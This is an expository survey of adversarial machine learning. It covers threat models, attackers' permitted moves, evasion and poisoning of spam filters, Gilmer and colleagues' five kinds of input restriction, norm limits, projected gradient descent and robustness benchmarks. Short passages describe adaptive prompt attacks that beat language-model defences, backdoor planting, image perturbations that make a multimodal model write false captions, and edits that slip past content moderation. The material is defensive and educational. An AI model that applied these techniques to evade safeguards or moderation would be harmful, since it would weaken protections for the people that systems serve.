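# The action space of an adversary attacking a machine learning system

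## Attackers, defenders and the moves open to an attacker

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and of what designers can do about it. The central part of such a system is a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to a collection of examples (the training data). Many of the models that researchers attack are classifiers, which take an input and return one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels an email "spam" or "legitimate", and an image classifier labels a grid of pixel values with the name of an object.

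Training a classifier and attacking one both use the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on a given input. L(f, x, y) denotes the loss of classifier f on an input x whose true label is y. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.30. Training changes the model to reduce the loss, while an attacker who cannot change the model changes the input to increase it.

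An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use this broad definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, although people often reserve the term for a slightly altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly. Under the broad definition, a spammer can make an adversarial example by writing an advertisement from scratch or by altering an old email. When an attack begins from an existing input, that input is its starting point. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) call the result a grounded adversarial example in *SoK*, a framework for comparing attacks on image classifiers.

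### What a threat model states

Whether a filter is secure depends on who is trying to get past it, so a security analysis begins with a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and action space.

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) instead uses "targeted" for an attack aimed at a particular input, such as one email. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) keeps that older sense and calls an attack "error-specific" if it seeks a particular wrong label and "error-generic" if any wrong label will do. Goals also differ in the harm they do. Getting an advertisement past a filter violates the system's integrity, and making the filter block a rival's ordinary mail violates its availability. Other attackers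 seek private information about the model or its training data.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they can at most send it queries and see the answers. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts, each of which an attacker may have or lack: the training data, the features (the measurements that the model receives), the learning algorithm, and the parameters that training produced. Designers test against white-box attackers to learn the worst case, whether or not real attackers know that much. Black-box attackers usually know something about the system. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors what a program does while it runs. Adding code that never runs won't change the detector's result, so the attacker needs at least a rough idea of what it measures.

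Fenaux and Kerschbaum define the action space as "the set of potential actions or strategies at the disposal of an adversary". For a spammer, it might include adding words, swapping them, misspelling them, or sending a picture instead of text. The attacker's actions and knowledge overlap slightly. Gilmer and colleagues treat a limit on queries as a limit on knowledge, while NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists query access among the attacker's capabilities, along with control of the training data. Both classifications are reasonable, since a query is an action that gives the attacker information.

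### The permitted set

An action space can be written mathematically as a permitted set, U(x), which contains every input the attacker may submit when starting from x. For example, if a spammer may change an email x only by adding up to 20 words, U(x) contains x itself and every version of x with one to 20 words added. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds of restriction, ranging from allowing only changes that no human could notice to setting no limit at all. Most of the work on images simply sets a maximum distance from x.

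An input can fall outside U(x) because it would get the attacker caught, or because it would be useless to the attacker even if it got through, like a spam email too garbled to sell anything. Fenaux and Kerschbaum express restrictions through a "distinguisher", a test D designed to output 1 for attacks and 0 for ordinary inputs. They mean it to cover every kind of restriction, though it describes the risk of getting caught more naturally than it describes uselessness.

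An attack is then a search:

x* = argmax L(f, x′, y) over all x′ in U(x)

In other words, the attacker searches the allowed inputs for the one on which the classifier is most wrong. A targeted attacker who wants the label t instead minimises L(f, x′, t). Biggio and Roli had already written a more general version, which replaces U(x) with a "space of possible modifications" and the loss with any measure of the attacker's success.

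The loss is a stand-in for the error. With two labels, if any member of U(x) fools the classifier, the member with the highest loss does too. This can fail with three labels. Suppose one permitted input gets a probability of 0.34 on the true label and 0.33 on each wrong one, while another gets 0.40 on the true label and 0.50 on a wrong one. The first input has the higher loss, yet the classifier labels it correctly and mislabels the second. Biggio and Roli avoid the problem by maximising the score of the strongest wrong label minus the score of the true label, a difference that is positive exactly when the classifier errs.

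The rules define U(x) but leave the attacker to choose the algorithm that searches it, so the quality of that algorithm depends on the attacker's skill and is not part of the formula. Fenaux and Kerschbaum build this separation into a game. The defender trains a model and sets up the test D. The attacker receives the information the threat model grants, runs a generating algorithm to produce a candidate, checks it against their own copy of D, and tries again if it fails. The attacker wins only if the submitted input passes the defender's D and then gets the wrong label. A better generating algorithm can replace a worse one without changing anything else in the game.

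Researchers have overestimated defences because a search for an attack can fail even when a successful input exists. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a detector of malicious PDF files worked on only 0.025% of samples, and they guessed that the detector's nonlinear form protected it. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for nonlinear ones. A search that followed the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's output changes fastest) defeated nonlinear classifiers too, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it against PDF detectors. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that later attackers showed to be weaker than their designers had reported.

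If one set of permitted actions contains another, the worst case in the larger set is at least as bad for the defender, since the attacker can ignore the extra options. So if researchers measure higher robustness against the attacker with more options, their search for the worst case has failed somewhere. Gilmer and colleagues call this result hardness inversion.

### One spam filter, several answers

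Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, ran an experiment that shows how much the outcome depends on which moves the attacker is permitted. Its measurements of filters are out of date, but its design is still hard to improve on. They took 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams, and trained a naive Bayes filter, then the standard kind. Such a filter gives each word a score for how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the email if the sum passes a threshold. If an email is 5 points above the threshold and the available words most typical of legitimate mail lower the sum by 1.5 points each, adding four of them will get it through.

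The attacker in the experiment knew the filter completely and aimed only to get spam delivered. The experiment varied only which changes the attacker could make, within limits that Dalvi and colleagues derived from what each change costs the spammer and what a delivered spam earns. They also built a second filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming email, this filter estimates how likely it is that the attacker's best disguise would make some spam look exactly like that email.

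| What the spammer may do to each email | Spams the ordinary filter missed, of 481 | Spams the attack-aware filter missed, of 481 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

These counts come from the runs with the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail. How secure the ordinary filter is depends on what spammers may change. It catches four spams in five if they leave their text alone, and none if they may add twenty words. Replacing words with synonyms is a tighter restriction, since most words have few synonyms, and 73 spams stay blocked. This comparison is inexact because the synonym trial used a version of the filter that takes account of how often a word occurs. The ranking of moves also depends on the defender. Adding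 words is the spammer's best move against the ordinary filter, but it achieves almost nothing against the attack-aware one, where synonyms work better.

### Attacks at use and attacks on training data

The attacks described so far target a finished model while it is in use, and are called evasion attacks. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training produces a faulty model. Barreno and colleagues call evasion attacks exploratory and poisoning attacks causative.

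Their example of poisoning also uses a spam filter, which its owner regularly retrains on new mail. Before a campaign, the spammer sends harmless messages made from the words of the coming advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two texts, so it learns to treat the advertisement as legitimate. The action space here is a set of changes to the training data, and Biggio and Roli's formula applies unchanged. The attacker picks the permitted change that does the most damage after training. Some attacks need access to both the training data and the inputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger the error.

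### Who moves first, and how often

The attack-aware filter in the table performed well partly because the defender moved last. Its designers knew which changes the spammer could make, and they assumed the spammer was still targeting the old filter.

Gilmer and colleagues explain why this is such an advantage. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defender's model produces, in the end, some fixed distribution of inputs, and the defender can collect samples of it and train on them. If the attacker moves second and can study the model, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn. The point has a simple mathematical form. Let a be an attack rule that turns each x into some member of U(x), and let E be the average over inputs. Then

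max over a of min over f of E[L(f, a(x), y)] ≤ min over f of E[max over x′ in U(x) of L(f, x′, y)]

On the left side of the inequality, the attacker commits to a rule and the defender fits a classifier to it. On the right, the defender commits to a classifier and the attacker finds the worst input for it. The left side is never larger than the right, because no rule fixed in advance does more damage to a given classifier f than the best reply to f. A defence tested only against old attacks has a score from the left side, but its users will mostly face attackers who adapt to it, as on the right.

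The gap can be enormous. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to each of 12 recent defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. (The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal.)

Real contests between attackers and defenders rarely stop after one exchange. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers misspelled incriminating words and added innocent ones, and in 2005 began to put the whole message into an attached image. Defenders responded with software that reads text in images, spammers added visual noise, and defenders trained classifiers on the look of the images. Even a filter that withstood every possible rewording would not have stopped image spam, because putting the message in an image was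 outside the permitted set of moves that designers of text filters had in mind. Biggio and Roli therefore urge designers to be proactive and simulate the attacks they can imagine before deployment, rather than reactive, waiting for attacks and then patching.

Repeated rounds of attack and defense can continue without either side winning. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter take turns, with adding words as the spammer's only move, the filter's performance kept alternating between two values. Innocent words added in one round became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped counting them as innocent. The spammer then dropped them, and once they had disappeared from spam, they looked innocent again.

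Both sides learned in that simulation. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes a less even contest over language models, in which the attacker revises a prompt after every refusal and gradually finds the defence's limits, while the defence typically learns nothing from the attempts it has blocked or let through. In the paper's tests, two adaptive attacks defeated both of the fixed defences. A defence that learns from incoming attempts avoids this weakness, but it also trains on data that an attacker wrote, which exposes it to poisoning.

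### Origins

The field began with spam filtering. Biggio and Roli date it to the work of Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and complain that many later authors date its start ten years too late. NIST goes back further, listing work by Kearns and Li in 1988 as an early case of evasion. That classification seems doubtful, because Barreno and colleagues say Kearns and Li's results concern errors that an attacker puts into training data.

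Dalvi and colleagues assumed that their spammer knew everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) called this unrealistic and studied attackers who must first find out how a classifier behaves. This separated what an attacker knows from what moves the attacker may make. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, set out a taxonomy of attacks, which their 2010 paper developed into a game with explicit moves for each side.

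The term "adversarial example" comes from a different line of work. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image classifiers had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the classifier return a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. They found one for every image they tried on every network they studied. The changes were usually too slight to see, and many of the altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data. Random noise was far less effective. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the figures hardly readable still left one classifier right 51% of the time, while tailored changes about a sixteenth as large reduced classifiers' accuracy to zero.

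The result drew many researchers to the subject, and many of them concluded from it that an adversarial example should be as close to the original as possible. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. The size of the smallest successful change shows how sensitive a model is, but a spammer has no reason to stop at that change and will use whichever permitted change makes the filter most confidently wrong.

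## Five kinds of restriction on the input an attacker may submit

Gilmer and colleagues classify action spaces by whether the attacker chooses the starting point and what the submitted input must preserve. For example, a spammer may write any advertisement that sells the product, but someone who streams a boxing match without a licence has to show that match.

The choice of starting point matters because classifiers make mistakes on ordinary inputs too. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of them. An attacker who can choose the input needs 20 tries, on average, to find one that the classifier already gets wrong, and can submit it unchanged. An attacker with one fixed input has a 1 in 20 chance that the classifier already gets it wrong, and otherwise has to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues call submitting unaltered inputs the test set attack. They point out that many defences against small alterations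 make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

The answers to the two questions distinguish five kinds of action space. Two of their names contain the word "perturbation", which means the difference between the submitted input and the starting point.

| Kind | Does the attacker choose the starting point? | What the input must keep | Scenario | Who is watching |
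| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indistinguishable perturbation | No | Everything a person could notice | None compelling | |
| Content-preserving perturbation | No | Its particular content | Pirated boxing match | Viewers, on the attacker's side |
| Non-suspicious input | Yes | The look or sound of a real input | Voice assistant, face blacklist | A householder or guards, on the defender's side |
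| Content-constrained input | Yes | Some payload, such as an advertisement or working malicious code | Spam, malware | The recipient of the spam; nobody for malware |
| Unconstrained input | Yes | Nothing | Stolen phone | Nobody |

Attackers may also lack the tools for an attack or have to build it from physical materials. Gilmer and colleagues treat these limits separately because they can occur with any of the five kinds of restriction.

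### The people in each scenario

The pirate streaming a boxing match wants the stream to get past an automated copyright checker. Viewers will put up with cropping, a wide border or a picture filmed off a television screen because they are getting the fight for free. Pirates already use such tricks. Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass a particular person works under the same restriction, because the victim must stay recognisable. However, Gilmer and colleagues count the people who see those pictures as neutral.

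Content-preserving changes still defeat commercial systems. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three services that screen images for forbidden content, using 1,000 pornographic images and simple edits that require no knowledge of the service. When the colours were inverted, as in a photographic negative, Amazon's service missed 44% of the images it had originally flagged. OpenAI's missed 8% and Google's missed 6%. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "content troll" who wants to get any objectionable picture at all onto a social network. The troll can choose the picture, so even a 6% success rate means trying only about 16 pictures on average, unless the network bans the troll after the first failure.

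In the voice assistant scenario, the attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement to make the device unlock a door or buy something. The audio must not make the householder suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues admit that the scenario conveniently assumes that somebody is in earshot and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. Researchers had already built one version of the attack using noises that triggered commands but that people could not understand, and another using a recording 99% similar to a clean one. It isn't obvious which is less suspicious, because in some rooms a short burst of noise might attract less attention than a recording that sounds slightly wrong.

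In the face blacklist example, every member of a gang is banned from a building. Cameras compare each visitor with the list, and guards, who do not know the banned faces, watch for odd behaviour and covered faces. The gang can send any member, in any disguise that looks like a real and mostly uncovered face. Without the guards, the gang could wear whatever fools the camera, so the action space would be unconstrained even though the software is the same.

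Spam has to carry its message to a reader, but it doesn't have to pass for a personal letter. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found that altered spam could defeat every text-message filter they tested, including phone apps and online services. They tried both visible and invisible alterations, after checking that the invisible ones survived delivery over real networks. Their attacks started from existing spam, but a real spammer could also write new messages, so the experiment covered only part of the spammer's action space.

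A malware author can rewrite the code in any way that keeps its harmful function working, because the code doesn't have to look legitimate to a human reader. A thief with a stolen phone has even more freedom. Nobody else is present, so the face shown to the phone's camera doesn't have to look real.

### The search for an attacker who must be indistinguishable

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make a change no human could detect, and found no compelling example. They accept that subtlety often helps attackers because it makes an attack easier to deny and may keep it working for longer. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) likewise treats conspicuous noise in an image as raising the risk of detection. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one, or a different starting point.

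Gilmer and colleagues rejected the cases that earlier papers had suggested. One was the stop sign, which a vandal can knock over. Another was a number plate that a traffic camera would misread but that would look normal to a police officer. They argue that a misreading would only bring in a human reviewer, so the driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate in any photograph. A third was a cheque that a machine would read as a larger sum. A bank teller who compared the payment with the image of the cheque would reverse the payment, so a traditional forgery might serve the fraudster better.

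Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) answered in *AdVersarial* with the example of ad blockers that recognise advertisements by sight. An ad network has to deliver particular advertisements, so it can't keep trying new ones until one gets past the blocker. It can study the blocker in full, because the software runs on users' own computers. It also wants users not to notice any changes. Tramèr and colleagues call the usual threat model of tiny changes to a given input "entirely appropriate" here, and their attacks succeeded every time against seven visual detectors of that period.

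They are right about the starting point. It is less clear that the altered advertisement must be indistinguishable from the original, because users never see the original. A visible pattern would work if users took it for part of the design. The advertiser who supplied the artwork could compare the two versions, but might accept a visible change to reach people who block ads.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) contains a stronger candidate from medicine. It describes a hypothetical insurer that pays for skin surgery only if a classifier confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could submit another patient's picture, but medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could detect the swap by comparing the picture with earlier ones. The dermatologist therefore has to alter the right patient's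 image. In a borderline case, even an expert reviewing the image may be unable to say that the classifier was wrong. The paper also describes a hypothetical drug company that alters scans from a trial and later has to publish them.

The reviewer in such a case sees only the altered image, which has to look like an untouched picture of that patient. It must therefore both preserve the content and avoid suspicion. Even if the insurer had the original, the alteration wouldn't need to be invisible. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that cameras store a hash of every image, a short code computed from its data, so that software could detect even a very faint alteration. They note that an attacker could get around this by fixing a patterned patch to the lens, which would be plainly visible in the picture. In their experiments, attacks prepared on a separately trained copy of the skin classifier left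 the real one 38% accurate when they used imperceptible changes and 1% accurate when they used visible patches.

More recent proposals concern pictures that honest people pass to an AI system. Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, made a model that describes pictures produce false captions by changing each colour value in an image by at most 1/255 of its range. A malicious publisher could use this to send readers to a harmful website. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), the attacker, perhaps a rival company, publishes doctored photographs of pets and landscapes. People download them and submit them to an image editing service, whose safety filter rejects them as violent or sexual. These are non-suspicious inputs, because in both scenarios the attacker can choose the picture and it only has to look normal to users, although a tiny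 perturbation is a convenient way to make one.

Text can be changed without any visible difference. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) altered the codes that represent a text in a computer, for instance by inserting characters that take up no space on the screen. They imagine a government that wants to protect a campaign of incitement from a social network's moderators, who don't know the language and rely on machine translation. Invisible characters would disrupt the translation without changing what the intended readers see. Misspellings would be visible, but sympathetic readers would probably tolerate them.

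None of these attackers would fail just because someone with the original could spot a difference, so the conclusion Gilmer and colleagues reached in 2018 still stands. But the newer cases show that some attackers cannot choose their starting point and must also avoid suspicion. An imperceptible change is a safe option for them, so a defence against it has some practical value.

### The distinguisher and the security game

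Fenaux and Kerschbaum based their test D on the distinguisher from cryptography, a procedure for telling two sources of data apart. They call D "human-like", meaning its abilities match those of a person or of any real detection system. As before, an output of 1 flags the input as an attack.

Let A be the set of all adversarial examples and B the set of all ordinary inputs. The gap between them is

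ζ = | Pr[D(x) = 1 for x drawn from A] − Pr[D(x) = 1 for x drawn from B] |

If D flags 3% of attacks and 1% of ordinary inputs, the gap is 0.02. Fenaux and Kerschbaum define indistinguishability as a gap of zero, meaning that D flags attacks and ordinary inputs at the same rate. They regard this as an ideal and define a looser property, stealth, for practical use. Stealth requires a gap of order log(n)/n, where n is the total number of inputs in A and B.

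Stealth is still a severe requirement. If D is given half a million attacks and half a million ordinary inputs, and flags none of the ordinary ones, it may flag at most six of the attacks, because the gap may not exceed about 0.000014 (using natural logarithms and a constant of 1). Both definitions oddly apply the words "indistinguishable" and "stealthy" to a single input, though the gap is a property of the whole set. A clumsy attack would therefore count as stealthy if it belonged to a large enough set of well-disguised ones.

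In the security game, the attacker checks each candidate input against D′, a copy of the test, before facing the real test, D. The two are identical by default, but they can differ. In the example of the gang at the guarded building, the guards act as D, and D′ is the gang's idea of what the guards would find odd.

The gang loses if it runs out of new disguises before one passes D′, or if the guards become suspicious of the disguise it uses. A disguise that gets past the guards must still fool the face recognition model while any further defences are running.

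Separating D′ from D lets the game represent two kinds of misjudgement. A gang whose D′ is too lenient will send someone to the door in a disguise the guards notice, and a gang whose D′ is too strict will throw away disguises that would have worked.

### What D leaves open when it stands for a person

D takes only the submitted input, but the attacker's copy D′, as the game uses it, also receives the true label and access to the starting point. This mismatch matters in Fenaux and Kerschbaum's own worked example, where D checks that no pixel in a picture of a handwritten digit has changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That check requires the original picture. For indistinguishable and content-preserving perturbations, D needs two arguments, D(x, x′), where x is the starting point and x′ the submitted input. The one-argument version suits the other three kinds, and for an unconstrained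 attacker D always outputs 0. Guards and ad viewers don't have the original, but observers in other scenarios may, so a threat model should state whether the observer has it.

Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people detect a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have any reason to search for one. Boucher and colleagues define their standard more specifically than most, by "the average human reader using common fonts". A program that reads the character codes would find the same change immediately. In their survey, however, Fenaux and Kerschbaum classify an attack that may completely replace 1,024 pixels as indistinguishable, without any evidence that people would miss it.

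People are also inconsistent. D returns one fixed answer for each input, but two guards may disagree about the same disguise, and one guard may be less alert at the end of a shift. Gilmer and colleagues allow for a probability of detection. The game could too if D's output were random, but someone would have to measure how often guards detect each disguise.

The boxing match raises a different difficulty, because any viewer can tell that a picture filmed off a television is a pirate copy. If D outputs 1 whenever a viewer can recognise the attack, the pirate loses the game, even though the stream succeeds in reality. D would have to output 1 only when the fight had become unwatchable, and no obvious function computes this. Researchers use substitutes, and the choice of substitute can determine the result. Alecci and colleagues scattered black and white pixels over images that OpenAI's service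 had flagged. When they required a score of at least 0.6 on a standard measure of structural similarity, 30% of the images got through. Without this requirement, more than 99% got through at some strength of noise, but at the highest strengths the images may be barely recognisable.

### Overlaps among the five kinds

Some of the five kinds contain others, though the five do not form a single chain. For a given starting point, the indistinguishable perturbations are a subset of the content-preserving ones, because a change that nobody can detect leaves the content intact. If the starting point carries the required payload, the content-preserving perturbations are in turn a subset of the content-constrained inputs, since every legible copy of an advertisement is still an advertisement. The unconstrained set contains all the others.

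Non-suspicious inputs do not fit into this chain. A boxing match filmed off a television keeps its content but does not pass for the official broadcast, while an ordinary letter arouses no suspicion but does not advertise anything. The set of non-suspicious inputs therefore overlaps with the set of inputs that carry the required content, but neither contains the other. The ad network needs an input from the overlap, because the altered advertisement must deliver its message without putting users off.

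*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a similar arrangement for images. Small pixel changes and slight spatial distortions fall almost entirely within the set of imperceptible changes. A visible patch falls outside that set but within a wider one, which contains every image that people and the classifier label differently.

A worst-case result for one kind of restriction therefore applies to another only if the first allows every input that the second allows. A filter that withstands every non-suspicious input may still fail against a pirate whose stream looks suspicious to everyone. A result for a small set of inputs may also fail on a larger set that contains it. In 2018 the best defence for pictures of handwritten digits had withstood every attack that changed pixels by at most 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit but altered only background pixels more than two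 steps from a bright stroke, and the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a single line across the picture at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model. The classifier made a mistake after a median of six tries.

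## Limits on how far an input may be changed

In research on images, the usual limit is a maximum distance from the starting point, and it depends on how distance is measured. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour image. The perturbation δ = x′ − x is a list of the same length, and a norm measures its size. Researchers mostly use four norms, and the table shows the size of δ = (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0) under each.

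| Norm | What it measures | Size of the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | How many values changed | 2 |
| L1 | The sum of all the changes, ignoring signs | 0.4 |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of the squared changes (ordinary straight-line distance) | 0.32 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | 0.3 |

Strictly speaking, L0 isn't a norm, because doubling every change should double a norm and it leaves the count the same.

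The norm ball of radius ε contains every input within distance ε of x. The attacker's permitted set is the part of the ball that consists of real images:

U(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and every value of x′ lies between 0 and 1 }

With only two numbers to change, the L∞ ball is a square, the L2 ball is a disc and the L1 ball is a square standing on one corner. The spammer who could add up to 20 words had roughly an L0 limit of 20, if the input has one value for each word in the vocabulary, recording whether that word is present. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) suggests L0 for such yes-or-no features.

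Limits in different norms usually allow overlapping sets of changes, with neither set containing the other. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, and the usual L∞ limit for it is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every number by that much produces an L2 distance of 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. But the L2 limit lets an attacker change a single number by 0.5, about 16 times what the L∞ limit allows.

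### Three attackers against a linear classifier

The effect of the norm is easy to see on a classifier that computes the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ + b, where b is a constant, and labels an input "legitimate" if the score is positive. Suppose an attacker wants to change the label of an input whose score is 0.6. A change (δ₁, δ₂) to the input alters the score by 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so the attacker wants to lower x₁ and raise x₂. The norm determines how best to divide the change between them.

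| Limit | Change that brings the score to zero | Fall in score per unit of ε | ε needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞ | (−0.086, +0.086) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.6 / 7 ≈ 0.086 |
| L2 | (−0.072, +0.096) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 |
| L1 | (0, +0.15) | 4 | 0.6 / 4 = 0.15 |

Suppose an attacker can change the two input numbers of a linear model. An L∞ limit caps the largest change to either number, so the attacker changes both by the full amount allowed. An L1 limit caps the sum of the sizes of the changes, so the attacker changes only the number whose weight is larger in absolute value. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker changes each number in proportion to its weight.

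The third column contains the dual norms of the weights w = (3, −4). The dual norm is the largest effect on the score that a change of size 1 can have:

‖w‖* = max of w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1

To reach the decision boundary of a linear classifier with weights w, an attacker needs a change of size ε = score / ‖w‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the change. Any larger ε lets the attacker flip the label. The dual of L∞ is L1 and vice versa, and L2 is its own dual.

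The three values of ε in the table measure different things, so having the smallest one doesn't make the L∞ attacker the strongest. That attacker's change of 0.086 to each number has an L1 size of 0.17, which is more than the L1 attacker needs.

The gap between the norms grows with the number of input values. Take a linear classifier with 3,072 weights, each +1 or −1, and an image with a score of 30. To bring the score to zero, an L∞ attacker needs an ε of 30/3,072, or about 2.5/255, which is hard to see. An L2 attacker needs 0.54, and an L1 attacker needs 30. Since no value can change by more than 1, the L1 attacker must alter at least 30 values. Tailored changes are much more effective than random noise partly because their effects add up. If every value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the total effect is 3,072ε, whereas changes in random directions mostly cancel and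 typically leave a total of about 55ε.

### Projected gradient descent

A neural network is not linear, but for very small changes around a given image it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient of the loss playing the part of the weights. The standard attack exploits this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. It is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual test of a defence. For an L∞ limit, each step is

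x(t+1) = clip( Π( x(t) + α · sign(∇L(f, x(t), y)) ) )

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, and Π is the projection onto the ball. The attack goes as follows.

1. Pick a random point in the ball around the starting point.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each value increased slightly.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value up or down by α accordingly. This is the L∞ attacker's move from the linear example. Under an L2 limit, the best step follows the gradient itself.
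4. Project onto the ball, by moving any value that has strayed more than ε from the starting point back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Clip to the legal range, so that nothing is darker than 0 or brighter than 1. Then return to step 2.

Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and the step is 2. A value that was originally 100 might start at 105. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 107 and then to 109, which the projection corrects to 108. A value that was originally 250 might go from 254 to 256. That is within 8 of the original but above the maximum brightness, so clipping sets it to 255.

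Projection is simplest for L∞, where the attack clips each change to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. For L1, it subtracts the same amount from the size of every change, stopping at zero, so the smallest changes disappear. Data whose fields must obey rules, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts, need other corrections.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, show why an attack has to apply its limits during the search. Their attacks limited the total change (the L1 norm), capped the change to any single value, and kept every value within its legal range, projecting onto all three constraints at every step. For comparison, they let an ordinary L1 attack finish and then trimmed its perturbation to fit the cap. Trimming lowered the attack success rate by up to 88 percentage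 points, because the attack could not move the trimmed amount to other values.

The same experiment tests the linear example's prediction that an L1 attacker should concentrate the whole change in a few values. In 18 combinations of attack, data set and ordinarily trained model, Shirian and colleagues could cap each change at 32/255 or less and keep at least 95% of the original success rate. Presumably many pixels have gradients nearly as large as the largest one, so spreading the change out weakens the attack only slightly. In one case, a cap of 2/255 raised the success rate from 97.4% to 98.3%. This is hardness inversion, so the uncapped search must have missed some attacks.

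### The usual budgets and current results

Mądry and colleagues set limits that are still in use. For MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, they allowed an L∞ change of 0.3 and ran 40 steps of 0.01. They point out that a limit above 0.5 would let the attacker turn every image a uniform grey. For CIFAR-10 they allowed 8/255, with seven steps of 2/255 in training and up to 20 in testing. The MNIST limit is about ten times larger, but most MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white. A change of 0.3 leaves those pixels on the same side of 0.5, so rounding each pixel to black or white would undo most of the attacker's changes.

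The defence was adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it resists them. Earlier work had often used a faster attack that takes one signed step of size ε. That attack cut an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, but classifiers trained against it at large limits resisted only that attack and failed against PGD. Training on PGD worked better, producing models with a robust accuracy (the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack) of 89.3% on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10.

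Those results are old, but they still show that measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches the permitted set. With the same permitted set, the MNIST model scored 93.2% against an attack using 40 steps from one random start, and 89.3% against one using 100 steps from 20 starts. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, therefore treat every measured robust accuracy as an upper bound, which a better attack may lower.

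The public leaderboard RobustBench reduces this problem by testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) catalogued RobustBench's 186 robust models in July 2026.

| Data set and limit | Models | Mean accuracy on unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
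| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes), L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ limit has a robust accuracy of 75.3%, up from 45.8% in 2017. The newest CIFAR-10 entries in the catalogue date from 2024, so the leaderboard provides little evidence of progress since then.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best robust model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. The test set attack, which submits unaltered images, would therefore need about 16 tries on average to find an error in the robust model and 200 in the ordinary one.

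### Small distances and visible changes

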